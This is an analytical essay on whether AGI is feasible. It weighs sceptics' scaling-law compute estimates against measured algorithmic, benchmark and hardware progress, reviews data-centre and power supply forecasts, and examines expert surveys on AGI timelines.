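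In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presented the dispute as a debate between two invented characters. His sceptic assumes the scaling curves hold and concludes that an AI able to write a scientific paper reliably would take 10³⁵ FLOP to train. Training it on B200 chips would use as much energy as the world uses in 190 years. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would also need about 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens of text. The sceptic estimates that the available data falls short by a factor of 100,000.

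That figure is the compute at which a model's text would be indistinguishable from a person's over the length of a scientific manuscript. This is an odd target, because perfectly imitating a human author is neither necessary nor sufficient for useful research.

Patel leaned towards the believer, putting a 70% probability on scaling, better algorithms and better hardware leading to AGI by 2040. He thought the outcome depended on whether models could learn from data they generated themselves. His sceptic objected that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could increase a model's underlying abilities. That objection was fair in December 2023, but later results in mathematics and programming have weakened it.

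In *The wall confronting large language models* (2025), the physical scientists Coveney and Succi base a similar argument on the exponents alone. They compare language models with Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity from random samples. Its error falls with the square root of the number of samples, which scientists already consider slow. The exponents for language models are much smaller, and reducing an error by a factor of k takes k^(1/exponent) times the resources.

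| Quantity | Exponent | Resources to halve it | Resources to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of a Monte Carlo simulation | 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| Avoidable loss (Besiroglu and colleagues) | 0.178 | 50 times | 400,000 times |
| Loss (Coveney and Succi's "generous" value) | 0.1 | 1,000 times | 10¹⁰ times |
| Loss against compute (Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.05 | 1 million times | 10²⁰ times |

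Coveney and Succi conclude that scaling can't make language models reliable enough for science. But they concede that the loss isn't a true measure of error, because a slightly wrong guess about the next word often does no harm. Their article covers only plain language models, not reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem in writing before answering.

Critics objected that the small exponents come from ignoring the floor. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, reply that the floor makes no practical difference, because it dominates the loss in a large model and the total loss still falls very slowly. They also argue on theoretical grounds that the exponent should be small, about 4/d, where d is the number of independent dimensions in which the data vary. They put d at about 100 for language.

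The point about the whole loss is correct, but it's weak evidence that scaling is unsustainable. As a model approaches the floor of unavoidable loss, the exponent for its whole loss approaches zero, so a nearly perfect predictor would have the worst prospects by this measure, only because it had little left to learn. The avoidable loss is a better guide. Reducing it tenfold from Grok 4's level would take about 2 × 10³² FLOP. Existing chips couldn't supply that much, but chips a hundred times as efficient as a B200 could do it with about 0.4% of the world's annual energy.

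Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that every generative task has a reliability ceiling that scale can't raise, because the context doesn't contain enough information to determine the right output. More context can raise the ceiling, except where the task itself is ambiguous. If missing information is the problem, though, a person with only the same context would face the same ceiling, so the argument gives no reason to think that machines must fall short of people.

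### Why ability can improve faster than the loss

The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens matter little. Suppose a 1,000-token solution to a mathematics problem depends on one crucial token. If a model's probability for that token rises from 1% to 90%, its average loss falls by only ln(90)/1,000, or 0.0045. A change that small would be hard to notice on a scaling curve, but it determines whether the model can solve the problem.

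Long tasks magnify small improvements in a similar way. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Sceptics can fairly use the same arithmetic to explain why impressive systems fail at long tasks.

The loss also doesn't reflect post-training, which is the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text in pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that until recently companies spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more compute on post-training by having models practise reasoning with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that this can replace 90% of the pre-training. In its illustrative example, a company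 that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

That is probably why OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Training compute had grown about a hundredfold with each earlier generation of GPT. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern.

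GPT-4.5 disappointed many people. Coveney and Succi cite it as a sign of diminishing returns, since it cost users 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o and was not substantially better at mathematics or science. The blogger tmychow disagrees in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. Meta released eight Llama 3 models of very different sizes within eight months, so the trend across them shows roughly what more pre-training achieves when little else changes. GPT-4.5 had about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and its benchmark scores matched or exceeded that trend. Both accounts can be right, because pre-training was still producing the usual gains but companies had found a cheaper way to get larger ones.

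*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a common scale by combining 1,324 of their scores on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. It assumes that each model has a single level of capability and each benchmark a single difficulty, and finds the values that best fit the scores. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at 2.51 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI says that o3 used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. o3 therefore improved on GPT-4 by nearly twice as much as GPT-4.5 did, with a much smaller increase in training compute.

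Reasoning models partly make up for this by using more compute at inference. They may write thousands of tokens before answering, and a company can run a model many times and keep the best attempt. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, 22 independent attempts give it a 90% chance of solving it at least once. Repeated attempts help most when software can check whether an answer is right, as it often can with programs and formal proofs.

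None of these routes appears in the sceptics' formulas. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes, about 61 times as long. If a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, GPT-5's failure rate must be about 61 times lower. That improvement would take nearly 10¹⁸ times the compute with an exponent of 0.1, and ten billion times even with an exponent of 0.178. Training compute probably rose less than about tenfold, since GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5.

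Extrapolating loss curves therefore greatly overestimates the computing power needed to make models more capable, at least for the abilities gained between 2023 and 2025. The estimates of Thompson, Patel's sceptic and Coveney and Succi may be correct for one method that nobody improves, but they aren't lower bounds on R.

### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. One simple way to improve it is to divide compute better between model size and training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. The scaling law fitted by Besiroglu and colleagues implies that a smaller model trained on more text would have reached the same loss with about 40% less compute.

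Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that general features of current language models fix the exponents in the scaling laws, whatever the data, while the coefficients (A and B in the Chinchilla formula) depend on the data and the details of the design. If so, better methods would shift the whole curve without making it steeper. Even so, with an exponent of 0.178, a method that cuts the avoidable loss by 20% at every scale lowers it as much as 3.5 times the compute would.

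Researchers disagree about how fast algorithms have improved. In their 2020 study, Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of improvements in ImageNet algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute, or slightly more than a doubling each year. Thompson later helped make a similar estimate for language models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined records of what companies charged per token with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. From April 2024 to November 2025, the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition, they attributed about a factor of three a year to better algorithms.

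Ho and colleagues report faster progress than earlier studies did. Other estimates include about 6-fold a year and 16- to 60-fold a year. The estimates probably differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving the highest scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell 1.7-fold. An estimate based on abilities that were new a year ago will therefore be much higher than one based on older abilities.

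The choice greatly affects the sceptic's totals. The table's last column shows how long better algorithms alone would take to reduce a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP to the amount used to train Grok 4.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to cut a requirement 1,000-fold | Years from 10³⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 | 17 |
| 6 times | 3.9 | 11 |
| 16 times | 2.5 | 7 |
| 60 times | 1.7 | 5 |

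This is an extrapolation too, and deserves the same suspicion as the sceptics' curves. A reduction of more than eight orders of magnitude is within the twelve that Forethought suggested software might eventually provide, but that figure was also speculative. The measured rates also describe how quickly the compute needed for a known level of performance falls. Thompson and colleagues warned that progress might be slower at the frontier, and that finding better algorithms might require more computing power. There is some evidence of the second problem. According to Epoch AI, most of the compute that OpenAI used in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. GPT-5's final run may have been smaller than GPT-4.5's, but developing it probably took more compute in total.

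### Recent gains and what they cost

In July 2025, the month Coveney and Succi published their argument, Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, the hardest tier, made up of research-level mathematics problems. The best model scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI published a corrected set in between, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but the corrections can't account for most of the rise.

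ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing intelligence as François Chollet defines it, the ability to acquire new skills. It puts a system into small game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the surrounding software the foundation uses to compare all models. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. The foundation says it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

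Jumps like these look more sudden than the underlying progress. In Ho and colleagues' model, a benchmark score follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises. It stays near zero while the problems are too hard, climbs quickly, and flattens near 100%. Steady progress can therefore take a model from almost no correct answers to almost all correct in a short time. After that, the benchmark can't measure further improvement.

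METR's time horizons have run into a similar ceiling, though they were supposed to be less prone to this because researchers can keep adding longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The result for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was at least 16 hours. The true figure could be far higher, so this result can't show whether the trend has slowed or sped up.

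Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of running the leading models on benchmarks has also risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models got larger and wrote more before answering. About half of the progress on GPQA-Diamond was associated with higher spending on inference, but the share was much smaller on tests of programming and competition mathematics. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 on an earlier ARC-AGI test.

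A machine that matches a person at $3,000 a puzzle arguably isn't a practical substitute for one, but high prices of this kind haven't lasted. If the price of a fixed level of performance keeps falling by a factor of five to ten a year, a $3,000 task will cost $300 to $600 after one year and $30 to $120 after two. The cost of the most capable systems is rising, but that matters for feasibility only if the cost of matching earlier systems stops falling.

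AI agents have done less well at actual research than on benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but in both the agents could do the technical work and still not produce research that experts would accept. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), likewise reads OpenAI's own results on real research tasks as flat.

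This is roughly the ability that Patel's sceptic estimated would require 10³⁵ FLOP. Current systems haven't fully achieved it, but they have come much closer than his estimate would suggest, since every existing model was trained with less than a millionth of that compute.

### Learning from less data

Patel's sceptic also objects that language models need far more data than people do. GPT-4, he says, had received the equivalent of 20,000 years of human input, yet models of the time still made strange mistakes. A model could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but fail when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. If 20,000 years of data weren't enough, he argues, two billion years might not be either.

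He blames the training method. A child who hears that the planets go around the Sun can immediately see the night sky differently. Each training example changes a network's parameters only slightly, so the network needs many examples of the same idea in different contexts before it can use the idea reliably.

Patel's believer points to the head start that evolution gives children, and also replies that much of a model's data is junk, so the count exaggerates how much useful text the model needs. Another reply is that a model can learn without changing its parameters. If a user puts a new rule into the prompt, a good model can often apply it at once. The sharp rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests this kind of learning, shows that models have become much better at it. However, a model loses what it worked out in a session when the session ends, unless somebody saves it or retrains the model.

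The shortage of text has been less of an obstacle than the sceptic expected. He predicted that high-quality language data would run out in 2024, but models kept improving, partly because reinforcement learning lets them generate their own practice material. This works well for tasks that a computer can set and mark by the million, but much less well for jobs such as running a company or planning a clinical trial, where one attempt takes months or years and nobody can say with confidence which decision caused the result. A person may learn such a job from a handful of examples, but a model that needed thousands would not be able to get enough practice.

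Poor data efficiency may therefore be the best argument for a long delay, but it doesn't support the claim that AGI needs too much compute. If the necessary examples don't exist, more chips won't provide them. A method that learns as efficiently as a child could also sharply reduce the compute required.

### What benchmarks can't show about generality

In a 2025 essay for Fortune, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeats his 2022 objection that the measures which improved with scale weren't the ones that matter. The same objection can be made against benchmarks. Their designers need tasks with clear instructions and easily marked answers, and companies can use reinforcement learning to train models on this kind of task. Scores may therefore rise faster than the models' ability to deal with vague instructions, uncooperative colleagues or a goal that changes halfway through.

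Combining many benchmarks only partly solves the problem, because a high average can hide a weakness serious enough to keep a system from being AGI. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't capture what a model can do. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall level predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves interpreting images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

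Several benchmarks have refuted claims that machines would never do some particular thing, but no benchmark can establish generality, because the untested tasks always outnumber the tested ones. However well a system scores, Van Rooij and colleagues can still call it a decoy that will fail somewhere else. A better test would randomly sample tasks from the work people are paid to do, including months-long projects with no answer key.

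## How much more computing power can be built

Whatever the value of R, the sceptic also has to set an upper limit on A, the resources that people could supply. Most of the published numbers on this come from Epoch AI, which estimates them from company disclosures, chip sales, building permits and satellite images.

The largest known training run is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Grok 4 took 25 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came out 28 months later, so the record grew about fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

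Some of these figures are uncertain. Epoch AI gives GPT-4.5 about three times GPT-4's compute but marks the estimate as low-precision, while the blogger tmychow used a figure of about ten times. The figures also stop in 2025, because the companies behind the leading closed models of 2026 haven't disclosed their training compute. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on LessWrong, guesses 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest of them. Fivefold growth from Grok 4 would have given 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP after a year, so growth may have slowed a little, but nobody outside the companies knows.

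### What a gigawatt can compute

Outsiders can estimate a data centre's power more easily than the size of a training run, so it helps to convert one into the other. Allow 1.4 kilowatts for each installed H100, half for the chip and half for the equipment around it. One gigawatt then runs about 714,000 of them, and in a year at 40% utilisation they perform

714,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

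Newer chips do more computation with the same power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts them in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. The table uses the H100's 16-bit speed for each equivalent and again assumes 40% utilisation. The power figures exclude cooling.

| Installation | Power (gigawatts) | H100-equivalents | FLOP in nine months | FLOP per gigawatt-year |
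|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gigawatt of H100s | 1.0 | 0.71 million | 7 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10²⁷ |
| Colossus 2 in 2026 | 0.95 | 1.1 million | 1.0 × 10²⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁸ |
| Colossus 2 when complete (2027) | 1.5 | 1.8 million | 1.7 × 10²⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁸ |
| Meta's Hyperion (2028) | 1.6 | 3.7 million | 3.5 × 10²⁸ | 2.9 × 10²⁸ |

The Hyperion row is the roughest because its power and computing figures come from estimates made five months apart, and because its chips may have improved less at 16-bit arithmetic than at 8-bit.

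Colossus 2 is the Memphis data centre of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. It ranks second in power capacity, behind the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle's capacity at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, somewhat more than the average power demand of the city of San Diego. Colossus 2 could supply about 20 times Grok 4's training compute in nine months if the companies that share it used all of it for one training run.

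The largest site under construction is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should reach 2.3 gigawatts in 2028. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Going from Colossus 2 to Hyperion on the planned dates would mean a doubling about every ten months, so either growth is slowing or the companies have not yet announced some of the sites that will open by then.

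### A forecast from 2024, checked in 2026

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year for the rest of the decade. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030:

| Constraint | What might be available | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
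| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays | Today's types of network | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The forecast was that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about ten thousand times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030 and would need about 6 gigawatts of power. It described what companies could do if they paid for it. Two years of data are now available to test its assumptions.

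Epoch AI expected electricity to run short first. It projected that AI data centres in the United States would grow from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 30 in 2030. By January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's AI chips had a power capacity comparable to New York State's peak demand of roughly 30 gigawatts. If half of that capacity is in the United States, as Epoch AI assumes in a separate projection, the country completed about half of the projected growth in the first two of the seven years.

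Connecting a site to the grid is slow. The 2024 study put the typical wait at five years for new power plants, ten years for new transmission lines and up to two years for transformers. Companies have responded by planning their own power supply. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) tracks more than 350 announced campuses of over 100 megawatts, and finds that developers of the largest intend to build and run off-grid power plants. Campuses are easy to announce, and many of these may never open.

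The cost of a power plant is a minor obstacle. A gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt, compared with about $17,000 for the H100s that use a kilowatt. The United States has also built on the necessary scale before, adding a net 250 gigawatts of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010. Pipelines, permits and climate commitments could still delay a project for years.

**Chips and memory.** Advanced packaging is the specialised step that joins an AI processor to its high-bandwidth memory. The 2024 study identified memory and packaging as the bottlenecks, and Epoch AI found in March 2026 that these two, rather than the supply of processors, had limited output in 2025.

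The study projected that production would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that each new chip would be 44% faster, which together would multiply new computing capacity by 1.9 to 2.9 a year. Since 2024 it has actually multiplied by about 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI, down from about 6 during the rush of 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips enter the sales figures. If the chip maker TSMC gave all its advanced production to AI, the study's ceiling would rise about tenfold, but none of that production would be left for phones and laptops.

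Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. That is almost 1% of the world's output, and it takes up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the Colossus 2 data centre will cost about $58 billion for 1.5 gigawatts when complete. At that price, $1 trillion buys roughly 26 gigawatts.

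Customers eventually have to repay this spending. If the equipment lasts five years, spending a trillion dollars a year means about a trillion dollars' worth wears out each year, and electricity and staff cost extra. Revenue is much lower but growing extremely fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its spending on computing reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

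A trillion dollars is less than 2% of the roughly $60 trillion that the world's workers earn each year, so AI that could do a large part of their work would easily pay for itself, but AI that mostly helps programmers might not. Funding for the largest training runs may therefore depend on earlier systems already being close to the AGI that sceptics say nobody can build, which makes finance a more serious constraint than power or chips.

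**Training data.** At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 800 trillion tokens. The 2024 study estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion. Companies could make up the difference by repeating text, adding images and video, or having models write training material. The last option would roughly double the compute required, according to a guess in the study. It is unclear how much the extra data would improve a model's reasoning. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* predicts that a 2028 model trained with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP will have less than a quarter of the data it should have, partly because newer designs use only a small fraction of their parameters on each token and therefore need more text.

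**Communication delays.** Chips work through a batch of perhaps 60 million tokens in parallel, but they have to exchange results before starting the next batch. If a company spread a training run across the United States on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, a signal would take about 55 milliseconds to go round, and each exchange would take two trips. That leaves time for about 240 million batches in 300 days, or 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens, enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The capacity of the links would limit the run more than the delays would. With one large network switch at each site, the company could manage only 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but more switches and fibre would cost little compared with the chips.

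Epoch AI's assumptions about power and chips have therefore held up well so far. It is much less certain that companies will devote several gigawatts to one training run. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported that Epoch AI projected in April 2025 that, on existing trends, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would draw 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion. The largest site planned for 2028 would have to quadruple in two years to match that.

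### Why growth may slow from 2027

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects AI progress to slow noticeably from 2027. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he said that halving a model's error takes about a million times as much compute. Companies have done that once and might do it again, but a third time is probably not feasible. OpenAI's o3 also cost thousands of dollars to run on a kind of puzzle that he thinks a person would solve for less than $5.

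In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from early 2026, Ord adds that reinforcement learning improves only some abilities, mainly those where a computer can check the answer. He says the same is true, to a lesser degree, of longer reasoning at inference. He thinks there could be further gains before the slowdown, because a lot of new computing power is about to arrive and companies can still benefit from larger pre-training runs.

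Ord's figure of a million applies to the whole loss, and the figure for the avoidable part is closer to 50. His point about cost is harder to answer. A company pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users, but it pays for inference every time a user asks a question. If better answers mostly come from longer reasoning, growth in use brings less profit to fund the next cluster. Reinforcement learning also grew quickly at first because companies could divert chips they already had. Once it takes up a large part of their compute, they can expand it only as fast as they buy more chips.

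There are other reasons to expect slower growth in compute around the same time:

- Training runs can't keep getting longer. After about nine months, a company does better to start later with newer chips and methods. Leading models should reach this limit around 2027, according to Epoch AI, and longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Without that third, fivefold growth becomes threefold.
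- The leading companies have been taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will use about 80% within five years, and after that they can't outgrow the industry. Keeping up fourfold growth would then mean more than doubling capital spending every year.
- Larger projects take longer to build, and investors want to see returns from one before they pay for the next. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* expects this to slow growth soon.

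*Slowdown After 2028*, another forum post, concludes that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. An increase as large as the one in the first six years or so after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years. The slowdown would be milder if demand stopped growing and chip makers cut their profit margins, because the same money would buy more chips.

Epoch AI itself is divided on the timing. Its *AI in 2030* argues that exponential growth in compute, investment and energy will probably last until 2030. The evidence from 2026 doesn't show a slowdown in spending. Anthropic's compute budget is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, which would be unlikely if demand were weak. But Ord's prediction begins in 2027, so strong spending in 2026 doesn't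 rule it out.

### The largest run of the early 2030s

In the low-end case, investors lose patience, nobody builds a larger site than those now under construction, and chips stop improving. Hyperion would still supply about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP over a nine-month training run, some 70 times the total used to train Grok 4.

The high estimate assumes that spending stays flat after 2026. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, including about 13 million that year. If they sell 2.5 times as many in 2026 as in 2025, and a dollar then buys 30% more computing each year, total sales will reach about 320 million by the end of 2030. The 2024 study assumed that one company could put about 26% of the world's chips into a single run. That share would be 83 million H100-equivalents, and running them for nine months at 40% utilisation would yield 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At Hyperion's efficiency,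 this hardware would need about 37 gigawatts, spread over many sites.

A plausible range for the largest training run of the early 2030s is therefore 3 × 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP. The top of that range would match the computation a brain performs over a lifetime of learning, even by Dettmers's estimate, but it is still 11 orders of magnitude below the 10⁴¹ FLOP that evolution used. A run above 10³⁰ FLOP would probably require AI to have accelerated the economy first.

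If growth slowed, companies would take longer to reach a given amount of compute. Starting from Grok 4, they would reach 10³⁰ FLOP in about 5 years if compute grew fivefold a year, 11 years if it doubled each year, and 19 years if it grew 1.5-fold a year. A forecast of AGI by 2030 would be badly wrong at the slowest rate, but AGI would still be feasible if 10³⁰ FLOP is enough. Better algorithms would bring it sooner.

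To show that AGI is infeasible, the sceptic would have to establish that computing power will stop growing for good before it reaches R. Ord's argument and the supply figures are evidence only about when growth will slow.

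## What surveyed experts and forecasters think

Researchers have surveyed AI experts about AGI for more than a decade. News reports of the results often merge the opinions that AGI is infeasible, that it is far off, and that current methods won't produce it. Only the first is the sceptic's claim, since someone who expects AGI in 2090 thinks it is feasible, and someone who thinks language models are the wrong design may still expect a better design within ten years.

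### Doubts about current methods

Sceptics often quote a figure from a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, conducted among its community for a report on the future of the field. Of the 475 respondents, about 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025). Landymore reported in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI.

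Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* describes the survey question as being about large language models, although the question covered every current approach. The 76% may also be a share of fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31%, for example, answered the questions on robots and other AI with a body.

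The society published its report in March 2025, before GPT-5 and later gains on benchmarks. The question was also loosely worded, so someone who expected AGI to come from larger models plus much more reinforcement learning could reasonably have answered either way.

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses of language models identified in the accompanying report, including poor long-term planning, an inability to keep learning, and the lack of a human-like memory for events. The report doesn't attribute these to a shortage of compute. If AGI needs a new method to fix them, nobody can calculate R from the scaling laws of the old one. The new method might need more compute or much less.

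In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews ran a smaller online survey of 103 researchers, covering both methods and feasibility. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. AGI here meant a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. Just over half the researchers (52.4%) thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, but only four (3.9%) thought nobody could achieve it. Another 22.3% thought it already existed.

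Cybernews had so few respondents that, even if it had picked them at random, the true share who think AGI is unachievable could easily be twice what the survey found. But most of the researchers who thought AGI needed a breakthrough clearly didn't think it was impossible.

### Where the well-known sceptics stand

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is probably the best-known critic of language models. He thinks AGI is feasible but that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and he favours systems that learn how the physical world behaves. *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes him as expecting AGI in "several years". His fuller wording in 2024 was "several years if not a decade", which is still earlier than many surveyed experts expect.

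Gary Marcus also objects mainly to the methods. He has long argued that to get closer to general intelligence, AI needs to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older programs. He has also doubted that AGI is near, and in 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that it wouldn't arrive by 2029. Neither position implies that AGI is infeasible.

Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI report, also criticizes current methods. In IBM's *Beyond big models*, she calls for combining different approaches instead of only making models bigger. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2025) goes further and calls deep neural networks in general poor candidates for AGI. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* gives the example that AI models learn much less well from video than from text. It says more compute or data wouldn't fix this, which contradicts the claim that compute is the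 obstacle, but it expects researchers to solve the problem eventually.

Toby Ord's forecast of slower progress from 2027 is about the timing of AGI, not its feasibility. Those who argue that AGI is infeasible include Dettmers, van Rooij and her co-authors, and Landgrebe and Smith.

### When machines could do every task

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers about timing since 2016. It published its latest results in September 2026, using answers it collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

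The main question in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* concerns "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." The question is close to asking when AGI will be feasible in practice, because a machine that cost more than a human worker wouldn't count.

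The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2042. The 50% date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines would be able to do every occupation, the 50% date was 2098.

The two dates are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could presumably do every occupation too, and the second date shouldn't be later than the first. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of whole jobs, with all their responsibilities and awkward cases, while "task" suggests something short and well defined.

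The method of combining answers also matters. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a survey that asked nearly the same questions as earlier rounds. Some participants name the years in which they think the probability will reach levels such as 10%, 50% and 90%, while others give probabilities for set years. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

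AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* compares this method with one that combines both questions, fits more flexible curves and takes the median instead of the average. All the dates in the table come from the 2023 answers.

| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, average of curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
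| Every occupation, average of curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same survey answers can put the 50% date at 2047, 2073 or 2110. A headline that gives only 2047 makes researchers look much more confident than they are.

The averaging method also hides any belief that full automation is infeasible, because it uses gamma curves, which always approach 100% eventually. No gamma curve can represent the opinion that there is a 30% chance machines will never do every task. The 80% date of 2843 suggests that some respondents seriously doubt full automation, but it is an extrapolation far beyond anything they estimated.

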